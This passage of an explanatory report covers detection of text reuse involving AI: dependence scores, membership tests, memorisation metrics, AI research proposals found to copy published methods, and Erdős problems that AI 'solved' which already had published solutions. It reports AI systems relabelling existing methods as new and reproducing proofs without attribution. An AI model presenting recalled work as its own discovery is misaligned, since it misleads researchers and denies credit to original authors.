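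Guo and colleagues also tried an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge, with four prompts. It flagged nearly every pair as plagiarism, including at least 99.7% of the clean ones. Its F1 was still 0.83, the same score that flagging every pair in this test set would give. A model that small is a weak judge by 2026 standards, so the result is little evidence about larger ones.

For the 2026 task, Guo and colleagues used a fast search to pick 1,000 candidates for each of the 200 suspicious papers, then reordered the candidates using the gain. The final score gave a weight of 0.75 to the top 2% of token gains and 0.25 to the original ranking. Reordering raised nDCG@10 from 0.69 to 0.81 when the first stage was an equal-weight fusion of BM25 and embedding searches. With a better first stage, it reached 0.83. The best competition system scored by Greiner-Petter and colleagues reached 0.80,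 but the comparison is not quite fair because Guo and colleagues chose their settings on 160 of the 200 test papers.

The method is well suited to ranking candidate sources. Candidates for the same paper tend to share its subject, so most of them get some gain from common vocabulary, and the real source only has to gain more than the others. The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to process every suspicious paper about 1,000 times. It also still depends partly on word matching. When a source was too long for the model's input, the program kept the passages that shared the most words with the suspicious paper, and in a heavy paraphrase these may not be the passages the writer used.

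### Two flags among 1,600 news pairs

According to the paper's abstract, a classifier built on SCDG predicted reuse for 0.125% of pairs of news articles about the same event. If that were a false positive rate, it would be far lower than the 20% on scientific papers, but the two figures come from different versions of the method.

The news pairs came from Multi-News, a collection that groups articles covering the same event. Guo and colleagues drew 8,000 pairs, each about a different event, and used 6,400 for training and 1,600 for testing. They then fitted a small statistical classifier to the mean token gain, the median token gain and the share of tokens with a positive gain. They trained it on the 5,432 PAN pairs and the 6,400 news pairs, labelling every news pair "no reuse". The classifier flagged two of the 1,600 test pairs as reuse.

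The table compares this classifier with simpler scores. All the cut-offs came from the combined training data, so the average gain has lower recall here than in the main benchmark. The share of clean paper pairs that were flagged is calculated from the precision and recall that Guo and colleagues report for 955 plagiarised and 404 clean pairs.

| Score | Plagiarised paper pairs flagged | Clean paper pairs flagged | News pairs flagged |
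|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of four-word runs | 94% | 34% | 32% |
| Average gain | 85% | 13% | 63% |
| Share of tokens with positive gain | 81% | 29% | 9% |
| Classifier on three gain properties | 83% | 41% | 0.125% |

The classifier that almost never flags a news pair flags two fifths of the clean paper pairs. The average gain, which produced the headline precision and recall, does best on clean papers but flags most of the news pairs. No version does well on both. The average gain probably flags so many news pairs because two reports of one event share names, dates and figures, and a few very large gains on those tokens raise the mean. The top-2% version used in the ranking depends entirely on the largest gains, but Guo and colleagues give no news result for it.

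Every plagiarised example in the classifier's training data was a scientific paper, and every news example was labelled innocent. The classifier could therefore have passed the test by recognising how gains are distributed in news pairs, without learning what independent writing looks like. Such training does not guarantee a low flag rate on its own, because a classifier fitted in the same way to four-word overlaps still flagged 30% of the news pairs. But nobody tested the gain-based classifier on news articles that a model had rewritten from one another, so there is no recall figure for news. Its flag rate of 0.125% could mean that shared topics do not mislead it or that it misses copying in news altogether.

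Nobody checked whether the articles in the 1,600 pairs were independent. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the pairs "reuse-unknown" and the flag rate a proxy. Outlets often reprint or rework agency reports, and some of the news pairs that Metales and colleagues checked by hand drew on a common source. If one article in a pair was a rewrite of the other, a good detector should have flagged the pair.

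A shared third source can make one text appear to depend on another even when the detector works as designed. If the newspaper's reporter and the radio reporter both attended the city engineer's briefing, the newspaper's article makes the radio report much easier to predict, although neither writer saw the other's work.

Common knowledge causes less trouble when the model has already learned it. Without the source, the model gives a high probability to "Paris" after "the capital of France is", so showing it a source that mentions Paris adds almost nothing. The method cannot discount facts that are common knowledge among the writers but unknown to the model, such as last Tuesday's closure of the Varn bridge. Showing the model any article about the closure would raise the probability of "Varn" and "steel". The researchers list as a limitation that shared entities, terminology, style or organisation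 can produce a gain without copying.

The opposite error can occur if the scoring model has memorised the source. If its training data contained the newspaper's article, the model might already give a reused word a probability of 0.90. Showing it the article might raise this only to 0.95, a gain of 0.05 nats, so a real copy would look independent. The PAN sources are public papers and the news collection dates from 2019, so the models may well have been trained on many of these texts. Guo and colleagues did not measure how much this affected their scores.

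### Giving both sides the facts

An older proposal deals with shared facts by supplying them to both sides of the comparison. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, set out to put a number on substantial similarity in US copyright law. They imagine a contest between two computer programs that must both output the disputed work *y*. The plaintiff's program may use the whole of the original work *x*. The defendant's program may use none of its protected parts. Both get a background *bg* free of charge, consisting of facts, unprotected elements and other relevant works on which the two parties have agreed. The derivation similarity is the difference in cost between the best programs each side can find:

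$$\text{DerSim}(x,y\mid bg)=C(y\mid bg)-C(y\mid bg,x)$$

*C* is the length of the program in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time adds one bit. Without the time term, a defendant could submit a very short program that generated every possible text until it reached *y*.

Suppose a program needs 4,000 bits to write out a poem from scratch but only 50 to copy it when given the original. The derivation similarity is the difference, 3,950 bits. If a text *y* does not draw on the protected parts of an original *x*, the two programs are about the same length and the difference is near zero. Translating the poem or shuffling its verses lowers the similarity only by the length of the instructions for doing so. A measure that counts changed letters would treat the translated poem as a new text.

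*Feist v. Rural* (1991) illustrates the role of the background. Feist, a directory publisher, had reproduced listings from a local telephone company's phone book, including four fictitious ones planted to catch copiers. There was little doubt that Feist had copied, but the US Supreme Court found no infringement because names and numbers are facts and listing them alphabetically is not original. Scheffler and colleagues therefore put the listings in the background, where both programs can use them. Both programs must then specify which entries to include, and the company's book gives the plaintiff's program no further help, so the programs differ little in length. Derivation similarity thus measures how much protected expression a work took, and it can be close to zero even when copying is certain.

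Scheffler and colleagues report that their framework agrees with the courts in all the cases they examined. This is weaker support than it seems, because someone must decide what counts as background before any calculation, and for *Feist* they took that decision from the ruling itself. No general method can find the shortest possible program, so a court would have to compare the best ones that the parties submit. A defendant could also hide the answer in the background, for example as two random-looking strings that add up to *y*. Scheffler and colleagues rely on the other side to object. When both programs are very long, the difference between them does not reveal a small amount of copying. The framework also leaves the cut-off for infringement to the court.

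SCDG is a rough, computable relative of this measure that uses a language model's predictions instead of the best program. It discounts only what the model has already learned, while Scheffler and colleagues discount whatever the parties agree was open to everyone. An investigator could combine the two ideas by showing the model the engineer's briefing in both runs, so that the newspaper's gain reflected only what it added to the briefing. The newspaper should then improve predictions of the radio report only a little and of the blogger's paraphrase much more. The judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* made a similar comparison when he checked disputed texts against the court opinion behind them. Guo and colleagues did not try this method, and it would work only when an investigator has found the common source.

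### Choosing the wording at random

SCDG tests whether one document depends on another. When the suspected source of copying is a model's training data, the question is instead whether a particular text affected the model at all. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) answered this question in *Hubble* for a set of models they trained themselves so that they could control the training data.

The researchers trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each size, they trained one version on the ordinary data and another on the same data with extra texts inserted. Some of the extra texts came from existing collections of paraphrase pairs, which are pairs of sentences that say the same thing in different words. The researchers picked one sentence from each pair at random to insert and held the other back. They also randomly assigned each pair a number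 of insertions: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. To keep the counts accurate, they removed web documents that matched the longer inserted texts and dropped short texts that already occurred in the data.

After training, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences in each pair. A pair counted as correct if the inserted sentence was more probable. A model that had learned nothing from the insertions would be right half the time. The models did better than chance from about four copies onwards, and accuracy rose with the number of copies.

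The random choice matters because a model can favour a sentence for many reasons, such as more common words, simpler grammar or similarity to other text on the web. The sentence held back is as likely to have these advantages as the one inserted, so they cancel out over many pairs, and any remaining preference must come from the insertion. With 1,000 pairs, a model with no memory of the inserted sentences would choose them between about 469 and 531 times in 95% of cases, so a count of 600 would be strong evidence. The baseline for a similarity score has to be estimated from control texts, which may differ from the real case in unnoticed ways.

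Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, state the principle in general form. Suppose a publisher picks a text at random from a set of possible texts 𝒳 and publishes it. Later, someone ranks the whole set by how well the model predicts each member, and concludes that the model was trained on the published text if it comes among the top *k*. If the model was trained independently of the choice, the false positive rate is at most

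$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

With only two paraphrases to compare, the published sentence would rank first by chance up to half the time, so a single pair is weak evidence. It would rank first in all of twenty independent pairs by chance only about once in a million times. A news site could get stronger evidence from one article by adding a random nine-digit number to it. If the model ranked the true number first among all possible numbers, the chance of a false accusation would be one in a billion.

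Comparisons made after the fact lack this guarantee. A newspaper might compare a model's predictions for its old articles with those for articles written after training ended, but the two groups describe different events. Zhang and colleagues also point out a problem with comparing a published article with an unpublished draft. Other people quote, review and summarise the published version, and their texts may be in the training data even if the article is not.

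The random choice therefore has to be made before training, so it can't be used in most existing disputes. A negative result is also weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model no longer showed memory of them, and the same number of copies had a weaker effect when the body of training data was larger. The paraphrase test also measures only memory for wording, because the two sentences it compares have the same meaning. Models can retain the content of a text without its wording. The researchers trained further models on reworded biographies of invented people, and these models could still supply personal details when asked. At high numbers of copies, the larger of these models supplied the details from the name alone more accurately than the model trained repeatedly on one fixed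 version.

### Memorised or merely common

A model may repeat a sentence from its training data word for word without having got it from that source. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may complete with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. Earlier studies would have counted this as memorisation if the whole sentence was in the training data and the model was likely to complete it this way.

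The prior-aware metric adds a second condition. A training sequence made up of a beginning *p* and an ending *s* counts as memorised only if

$$P(s\mid p)>m\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>n$$

The left-hand condition requires the ending to be likely after its own beginning. The ratio compares this with how likely the ending is in general, which the researchers estimate by averaging its probability after each of 5,000 randomly chosen passages of training data. If "John Doe" has a probability of 0.30 after the murder sentence and 0.10 on average, the ratio is only 3. An ending with the same 0.30 but an average of 0.0001 has a ratio of 3,000. Like SCDG, the ratio compares a text's probability with and without one specific context.

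In tests on the Llama and OPT models, Tiwari and colleagues found that 55% to 90% of the sequences counted as memorised under the older definition did not meet the new one. The failure rate was highest for four-token endings that named a person, place or organisation, which are the easiest for a model to guess. About 40% failed in another set, where each 100-token sequence occurred only once in the training data. The share that passed generally fell as the models grew, so the researchers infer that larger models reproduce more text by generalising.

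These percentages depend on *n*, which Tiwari and colleagues set for each model at the average ratio for sequences known to be easy to predict. They say this doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate. They checked the ratio against a more direct measure, counterfactual memorisation, which is the difference between a model's predictions when it is trained with and without the sequence. For 50 sequences from Wikipedia and a small GPT-2 model, the correlation was 0.71, so the ratio explained about half of the variation in counterfactual memorisation. The direct measure required retraining the model once for every sequence, which isn't feasible for a commercial system.

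The metric has two further limits in disputes over AI output. It was designed for models that have only been trained on web text, and the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot could distort the estimate of *P(s)*. It also applies only to exact continuations, so it could not score a chatbot's retelling of the Varn article in new words.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) uses the same comparison to define a form of copyright protection that does cover rewording. The name refers to the software practice of having engineers who have never seen a product rebuild it from a description of what it does. In the definition, β is the probability that a user would produce something substantially similar to one of a set of copyrighted works even if the model had been trained without them. The lower β is, the more blameless the user. A model offers clean-room protection if the probability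 of copying in the real world stays below a limit κ that depends on β. A model can therefore meet the definition even when it produces similar text, if the user was likely to produce that text anyway, for instance by asking for it in detail. Measuring β directly would require retraining the model without the works.

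## AI research proposals and proofs that had already been published

Someone can copy a research idea without reusing a sentence of the paper that first described it, because the method can stay the same while the vocabulary, notation and stated purpose change. To look for this kind of copying in AI output, specialists have searched for the published origins of machine-written research proposals, and mathematicians have checked whether the "open" problems that AI systems solved already had published solutions.

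### Fifty documents and thirteen experts

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had 13 experts rate 50 research documents that language models had written. They told the experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source, whereas earlier studies had asked experts whether such documents were novel and feasible.

The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (the proposed method matched existing work step for step). A 4 meant that the document borrowed heavily from a few earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism.

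They generated 36 of the documents with a research agent, a program in which a language model searches the literature and then proposes projects. The agent's design came from a 2024 study by Si and colleagues. Twelve experts each received five proposals and rated the three closest to their own expertise, often spending more than an hour on a single proposal. The other 14 documents were examples from Si and colleagues' study and from the AI Scientist, an agent built by the company Sakana AI.

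When an expert reported copying, Gupta and Pruthi asked the researchers who wrote the supposed source whether they agreed. Those researchers confirmed plagiarism in 12 documents (24%). Including the claims that nobody had verified brought the total to 18 (36%). Only two documents received a score of 1.

### The "resonance graph"

One of the proposals was a method for estimating how far to trust a language model's answer. A program asks the model the same question several times, scores how similar each pair of answers is in meaning, and links the answers in a network weighted by those scores, which the proposal called a "resonance graph". Strong links mean that the answers agree and the model is probably confident, while weak links suggest that it is guessing.

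Lin and colleagues had already published this approach in 2023, using the term "weighted adjacency matrix", the usual mathematical name for a network written as a grid of numbers. Suppose a model says three times how long the Varn bridge repairs will take, answering "six weeks", "a month and a half" and "three days". The first two answers might score 0.9 for similarity, and each might score 0.1 against "three days". A resonance graph shows the answers as three dots joined by lines with those scores, and an adjacency matrix lists the same scores in a three-by-three table. Both methods estimate the model's uncertainty from the same numbers.

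Word matching finds little overlap here because the invented term replaces the standard one. An embedding search would probably return Lin and colleagues' paper among many others on model confidence. Experts who know that paper can see the match, but others may think the idea is new because its name is new.

### The detectors' problem was finding the source

Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had an agent built on GPT-4o write 480 proposals, each deliberately plagiarised from a single published paper. Two language models, one from the GPT family and one from the Claude family, judged the proposals. In one condition the models received the source paper, and in another they had to find it through Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The researchers also tried OpenScholar, a system that answers questions by searching scientific papers, and Turnitin,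 the commercial checker, on a subset of 36 proposals.

| Detector | Source supplied? | Proposals tested | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models as judges | Yes | 480 | about 89% |
| Language models with academic search | No | 480 | 51% and 69%, depending on the model |
| OpenScholar | No | 36 | 0% |
| Turnitin | No | 36 | 0% |

Gupta and Pruthi concluded that retrieval was the bottleneck, and the figures support this. If the judges assessed a retrieved source as well as a supplied one, the searches must have found the right paper for about 57% of the proposals with one model (0.51/0.89) and 78% with the other (0.69/0.89). Faulty comparison accounted for 11 percentage points of the errors, and failed searches for another 20 to 38. Searching sentence by sentence can work much better for a long paper, as the 2026 PAN competition showed, but a short proposal contains less text to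 search with.

Turnitin predictably caught none of the 36 proposals, since it matches wording and theirs was new. But with a subset this small, a tool that caught 8% of such proposals would still miss all 36 about one time in twenty.

Accuracy in these results is recall, because all 480 proposals were plagiarised. A judge that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%, and the small Llama judge that Guo and colleagues tested on scientific papers did almost exactly that. The 89% therefore doesn't show that the models can tell a source from another paper on the same topic. To test that, the judges would also have needed related papers that were not the source. The missing control weakens the conclusion about retrieval less, because that conclusion rests on how much the same models' scores fell when they had to search.

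### How far to trust the 24%

The paper's anonymous reviewers for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) objected that the experts' instructions invited confirmation bias. Gupta and Pruthi replied that in software testing, people who expect bugs find more of them, and others can then confirm each bug objectively. The comparison is only partly apt, because a programmer can confirm a bug by running the program, whereas the overlap between two methods is a matter of degree. One reviewer also pointed out that the check relied on asking source authors to confirm a suspicion of plagiarism. They know their method better than anyone, but they aren't disinterested judges of whether someone has copied it.

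Telling experts to look for copying is still a defensible way to find it, because experts asked only to rate novelty have no reason to spend an hour searching for an obscure earlier work. Even experts told to look for copying could miss sources they haven't read, so the true rate could be higher than the one they found.

Several features of the sample make the exact figure uncertain:

- Each of the 36 newly generated proposals had a single rater, so there is no measure of how often two experts would have agreed.
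- Forty of the 50 documents came from one agent design, and other agents may copy more or less often.
- The first author of the study was one of the 13 experts. In exploratory work he had scored ten of the published examples and given six of them a 4 or 5. He adjusted the scores after hearing from the source authors, and the adjusted scores are part of the 24%. If all six stayed at 4 or above, only 6 of the other 40 documents (15%) were verified cases. If none did, 12 of the 40 (30%) were.
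- Even for a random sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval around 24% would run from about 14% to 37%.

The largest gap is that no human-written proposals were rated in the same way. The AI Scientist's developers argued that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that human authors also commonly make, but only a comparison with human-written work can show how common they are. In response to the reviewers, Gupta and Pruthi built a rough substitute from PeerRead, a collection of papers with their peer reviews. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet extract any plagiarism concerns that the original reviewers had raised about 990 human-written papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017. The share of papers with concerns equivalent to a 4 or 5 was about 3.3% overall, ranging from 0.8% at the ACL conference to 6.3% at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

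Those reviewers had not been told to look for copying, so the comparison is between a primed search and an unprimed one. Priming alone would explain the gap only if it raised the detection rate about sevenfold, or about fourfold if ICLR is the right comparison. An hour of determined searching might plausibly account for some of that increase. The PeerRead papers also came from a different period, and most were finished studies rather than proposals.

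*IdeaTaste* (2026), a study comparing the research preferences of language models and people, gives another human baseline. It broke 1,136 human-written 2026 papers about automated research into parts and checked whether the literature up to 2025 already contained each one. An earlier paper matched the motivation of 37% of the papers and the problem of 19%, but the proposed approach of only 3.4% and the research plan of 3.0%. Some of these matches come from researchers continuing their own earlier work.

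The breakdown shows why an overlap score should treat each part of a paper separately. Researchers often study the same problem for the same reasons, so a match there is weak evidence of copying, while matching methods are much rarer. Both human baselines are close to 3%, so the AI documents in Gupta and Pruthi's study probably did overlap with earlier methods more often than human work does. Neither baseline used experts searching for a source, so the size of the difference remains unknown.

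### Why other reviewers found AI proposals more novel

Si and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite result. Their expert reviewers judged AI-written proposals more novel, on average, than those written by human researchers. Gupta and Pruthi used the same agent and still found copying, even though the agent is explicitly instructed not to copy or build on the papers it retrieves.

The two results can both be true. Reviewers judge novelty against what they already know, so a paraphrased method from a paper they have not read will seem new. The average novelty rating can also be high even if a sizeable minority of the proposals are copies. Si and colleagues had human proposals for comparison but did not ask reviewers to look for sources, while Gupta and Pruthi asked experts to look for sources but had no human proposals for comparison. An experiment could combine the two designs by mixing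 human and AI proposals, hiding who wrote them and asking experts to look for the source of each.

Rating novelty is still the common approach. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) cites Gupta and Pruthi's findings as a reason to validate AI-generated claims carefully, but it models its expert evaluation on Si and colleagues' evaluation.

Gupta and Pruthi also found that AI-generated research was less varied than human research on the same topics. Embeddings of the AI titles and abstracts were 0.81 times as spread out as the human ones for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.72 times for GPT-4o. A classifier could tell AI from human texts about 98% of the time. Because the AI texts vary less, two people who ask the same model for ideas on one topic may receive similar proposals without either having copied the other.

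### Open problems with published solutions

Mathematics is a cleaner test in one respect, because experts can usually agree whether an earlier proof answers the same question. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems in his papers. Thomas Bloom launched a website in 2023 to collect them. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

On the Erdős problems site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and did not find one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had located solutions to ten problems labeled open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list the ten in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), along with ten others on which the literature contained noteworthy partial progress. The model did well at retrieving existing solutions, some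 of which were in papers that did not mention Erdős's question.

Google DeepMind tried the whole list in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe running Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia's own checking step kept 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of them:

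| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a misread or badly stated problem | 50 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |

In the first version of the paper, Aletheia's solutions to five of the 13 problems were new, at least in part. For five others, it had found a solution in the literature, and for the remaining three, it had produced its own argument before the team discovered an earlier solution. A few days after publication, the team moved one more problem into this last group, leaving four new results and nine problems with an earlier solution.

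The team had once counted nine apparently new results, but the number fell as they searched the literature and then showed the solutions to outside experts. Feng and colleagues report that this search took longer and was harder than any other part of the project, including checking whether the proofs were correct.

Mathematicians also found earlier solutions to Problems 1026, 333 and 281 after other teams had announced AI solutions as new. Problem 333 briefly drew attention on social media as a success for GPT-5.2 Pro, although Aletheia had already found the published solution.

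*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives later totals from a community wiki that the mathematician Terence Tao set up to track AI work on the problems. By 30 June 2026, the wiki listed 57 problems that AI had solved without significant human involvement and for which nobody had identified comparable literature. For another 24, someone later found comparable literature. So about 30% of these 81 apparently new solutions had a precedent. That share could rise as people keep searching, because they may find comparable literature for some of the 57.

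Feng and colleagues attribute the high rate to the problems' obscurity. They note that human mathematicians rarely publish results that turn out to be redundant in this way, but that many of the AI solutions were so simple that nobody would have noticed them had they come from a person. Bannai and Bannai answered Problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently unaware that Erdős had asked the question. In 1947, Marshall Hall published a counterexample that settles Problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it.

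The rate would probably be much lower for famous problems, where many specialists would recognise an earlier solution. AI systems have since been applied to harder problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI released solutions from its Astra model to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. All ten came with certificates from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. A certificate shows that a proof is correct, but not whether anyone had proved the result before.

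Failing to find an earlier proof does not show that none exists. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős Problem 728. KoishiChan, a forum participant who had often found precedents for AI solutions, searched for an earlier proof and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore describes the problem as solved by AI with no prior literature found, and adds that such literature could still exist. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result and is one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier work by Carl Pomerance. Much of a new theorem's proof can therefore come from existing work.

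### Four rediscoveries

Feng and colleagues call a result an "independent rediscovery" when Aletheia produced a correct solution and the team later found an earlier one. They searched the log of Aletheia's reasoning to check whether the system had taken the solution directly from the literature. The log is stronger evidence of independence in some of the four cases than in others.

| Problem | Earlier solution | Evidence about access |
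|---|---|---|
| 397 | Question in the 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad | No direct copying in the log, but possible exposure in training |
| 659 | 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, covering most of the argument | Post not opened during the run, but possible exposure in training |
| 935 | Online comment by Wouter van Doorn, 20 November 2025 | Page not opened during the run, and comment written after the base model's training data ended |
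| 1089 | Remark in Bannai and Bannai's 1981 paper | Paper not opened, but its sequel mentioned many times |

Problem 935 provides the best evidence that an AI proof was produced independently of a particular text. It concerns the "powerful part" of a number, which is what remains after removing every prime that divides it only once, so the powerful part of 12 = 2² × 3 is 4. Erdős asked, among other things, whether the powerful part of n(n+1)(n+2) can exceed n² by an arbitrarily large factor.

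Aletheia used a Pell equation, x² − 8y² = 1. Any solution gives two neighbouring numbers, n = 8y² and n + 1 = x², that are both equal to their own powerful parts. Together they contribute slightly more than n² to the powerful part of the product. Aletheia then needed solutions where n + 2 is divisible by the square of a large prime. With x = 99 and y = 35, the three numbers are 9,800, 9,801 and 9,802. The last is 2 × 13² × 29, so the product's powerful part is more than 169 times n². Aletheia proved that this extra factor can be arbitrarily large.

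Van Doorn recognised the construction as the one in his own comment on a related problem, posted about two weeks before Aletheia's run. If the dates and log are right, Aletheia did not get it from him. But like the newspaper and the radio station in the Varn example, he and Aletheia could have drawn separately on the same earlier material. Mathematicians have long used Pell equations to produce neighbouring powerful numbers, and Feng and colleagues call the argument well known to experts and the level of a graduate exercise.

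By contrast, Feng and colleagues call Aletheia's solution to Problem 1089 a very likely case of "subconscious" AI plagiarism. The problem asks how many points in a high-dimensional space guarantee a given number of different distances between them. According to its log, Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, so the result met the team's definition of an independent rediscovery. But Aletheia repeatedly mentioned that paper's sequel, which has almost the same bibliographic details, and cited it in the solution.

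They use that phrase for a model that reproduces knowledge from its training without attribution. A log of the run cannot rule this out, because it does not cover training. The solution may also have reached the model indirectly, through lecture notes or a later paper that restated it. Formal verification does not help either. The team recommends that humans always write the mathematics papers, even when the AI's argument is entirely correct, because only a person can be held accountable for attributing results properly.

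Attribution errors can be evidence of how an AI system used earlier work. Aletheia's solution to Problem 652 relied on a published theorem about points and curves. The raw output gave the wrong exponents and credited the theorem to a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir, where the team could not find it. The team replaced it with the correct version from a 1998 paper by the same two authors. A system working from the 1998 paper would probably have copied the exponents correctly, so the mistake suggests a faulty memory of the literature. This kind of evidence is unusual, and there would have been none if the system had recalled the theorem correctly.

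### Why the text of a proof can't settle the question

A match between two proofs is evidence of recall only to the extent that an independent solver would have been unlikely to produce the same one. The relation can be written as

$$\frac{P(\text{recall}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{derivation}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{recall})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{derivation})}\times\frac{P(\text{recall})}{P(\text{derivation})}$$

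where "recall" means that the model reproduced a proof from its training and "derivation" that it worked the proof out. Suppose the two are equally likely before anyone compares the texts, and a model that recalls a proof matches the published version 90% of the time. If the problem has one natural solution, which 75% of independent solvers would find, a match raises the probability of recall only from 50% to 55%. If only 1% of independent solvers would choose the same route, it raises the probability to 99%.

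Estimating that share is hard, and a strange-looking detail can mislead. Problem 397 involves the central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose n things from 2n. The first few are 2, 6, 20 and 70. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether only finitely many products of different coefficients are equal to each other. Aletheia's answer is that there are infinitely many, and one member of its family of examples is

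$$C_3\,C_4\,C_{50}=C_2\,C_6\,C_{49}$$

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same family. The most distinctive number in it, 50, follows from the choice of the smaller coefficients. Two systems that freely made the same choice would both arrive at 50, even without a common source. C₃C₄ is 1,400 and C₂C₆ is 5,544, so the left side needs another factor of 3.96. The ratio of a coefficient Cₓ to the one before it is always 4 − 2/x, which equals 3.96 only when x is 50.

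A model can recall a proof and present it in new notation, and two people can independently derive the same proof and write almost the same lines because there are few ways to write the argument. Wording alone therefore doesn't show whether a proof was copied. The dependence tests described earlier have the same problem, because two independent proofs of a theorem share steps just as two independent reports of an event share facts.

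The remaining term, the probability of recall before the comparison, depends on what the model had seen in training. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders cannot test claims that a commercial model reasoned its way to a result, because the training data is secret, the model changes over time, and researchers seldom publish the full record of their prompts. Mossel proposes that anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system should release the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the complete transcript. IBM's Granite models come close to this standard, but none of the major commercial models has public training data.

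Mossel also describes how a rediscovery can lead to a false claim of novelty without anyone lying. A model usually reports that it searched and found no precedent, rather than calling the result its own discovery, and the user then announces the result as new. This fits several of the Erdős cases, in which people announced results without a thorough enough literature search.

Finding a near-duplicate of the proof in the training data would show that the model had access to the solution, but the model might still have derived it. The argument therefore goes too far when it relies on whether a near-duplicate exists to decide between reasoning and plagiarism. A direct test would train the same model with and without the proof and compare how often each version solves the problem, but this is impractical for a large commercial model.

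It takes less work to use problems whose solutions no one has published. The mathematicians who wrote the ten research questions in First Proof, released in February 2026, had already solved them but withheld the answers until AI systems had tried. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, expert reviewers judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia. Those systems could not have recalled the withheld proofs, although they could still have reused published lemmas or close variants without credit.

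## What commercial plagiarism checkers measure

Turnitin's software matches text, so it is less surprising that it matched none of the reworded research proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave it. The company sells the software to universities under its own name, to authors as iThenticate and to publishers as Crossref Similarity Check. Such checks are common in scientific publishing. *How do oncology journals approach plagiarism?* reviewed 241 journal websites and found that 207 journals indicated that they used similarity software or another checking method.

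### What the similarity score counts

Turnitin answers "No" to the question of whether it checks for plagiarism. It looks for matching text and leaves the judgment to the instructor. The software compares a submission with current and archived web pages, periodicals and other publications, and papers that students have already submitted. The similarity score is the share of the submission's words that match something in those collections:

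$$\text{similarity score}=\frac{\text{matched words}}{\text{total words}}\times 100\%$$

(Turnitin's own guide describes the division upside down, but a score between 0% and 100% requires this order.)

A 2,000-word essay with 500 matched words gets a similarity score of 25%, whether those words are five properly cited quotations or a whole section taken without credit. Bibliographies and common phrases also count as matches. A copied passage adds less to the score of a longer document. One copied paragraph of 140 words in a 30,000-word thesis gives a score of 0.47%, which the software rounds to 0%. Instructors choose which collections to search for each assignment and can filter out quotations and references, so the same essay can get different scores in two courses.

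The score also doesn't show who copied whom. Turnitin gives the example of Eric, who submits his classmate Jane's paper as his own and scores 25%. Jane hands in the same paper a few days later and scores 100%, because Eric's submission is now in the collection. A further check after the deadline shows that the two papers match, but someone still has to find out which student wrote it.

### The AI-writing score and the paraphrase label

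Turnitin shows a percentage for text that a machine probably wrote, separate from its similarity score, and describes the two scores as "completely independent". A classifier gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1, based on how predictable the wording is, and labels sentences above a cut-off as AI-written. The AI-writing score is the percentage of assessed sentences that received this label.

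Turnitin claims a false positive rate below 1%, which it tests on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release. At 1%, a university that receives 10,000 essays written entirely by people would wrongly flag 100. The company withholds scores from 1% to 19% because of the risk of false positives. It also lets some AI text go undetected to make fewer false accusations, so a document it marks as 50% AI-written could be as much as 65%.

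The percentage appears less dependable for mixed texts. In an independent test, Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays with varying amounts of AI text through Turnitin. The results suggest that detectors may overstate minor use of a language model and understate heavier use, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026).

Turnitin's paraphrase label is easy to mistake for a sign of copying. The report highlights probable AI text in cyan, or in purple if a paraphrasing tool has probably reworked it as well. According to Srinakharinwirot University's library slides, *AI Paraphrasing Detection in Turnitin* (2026), the paraphrase model runs only on text that the AI-detection model has marked as AI-generated. A student who rewords a published article by hand should therefore get neither colour. A student who has a chatbot write up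 their own notes and then runs the result through a paraphrasing tool could get purple without having copied anyone.

### What the companies don't publish

Several facts that a reader would need to interpret these percentages are missing from the companies' explanations of them:

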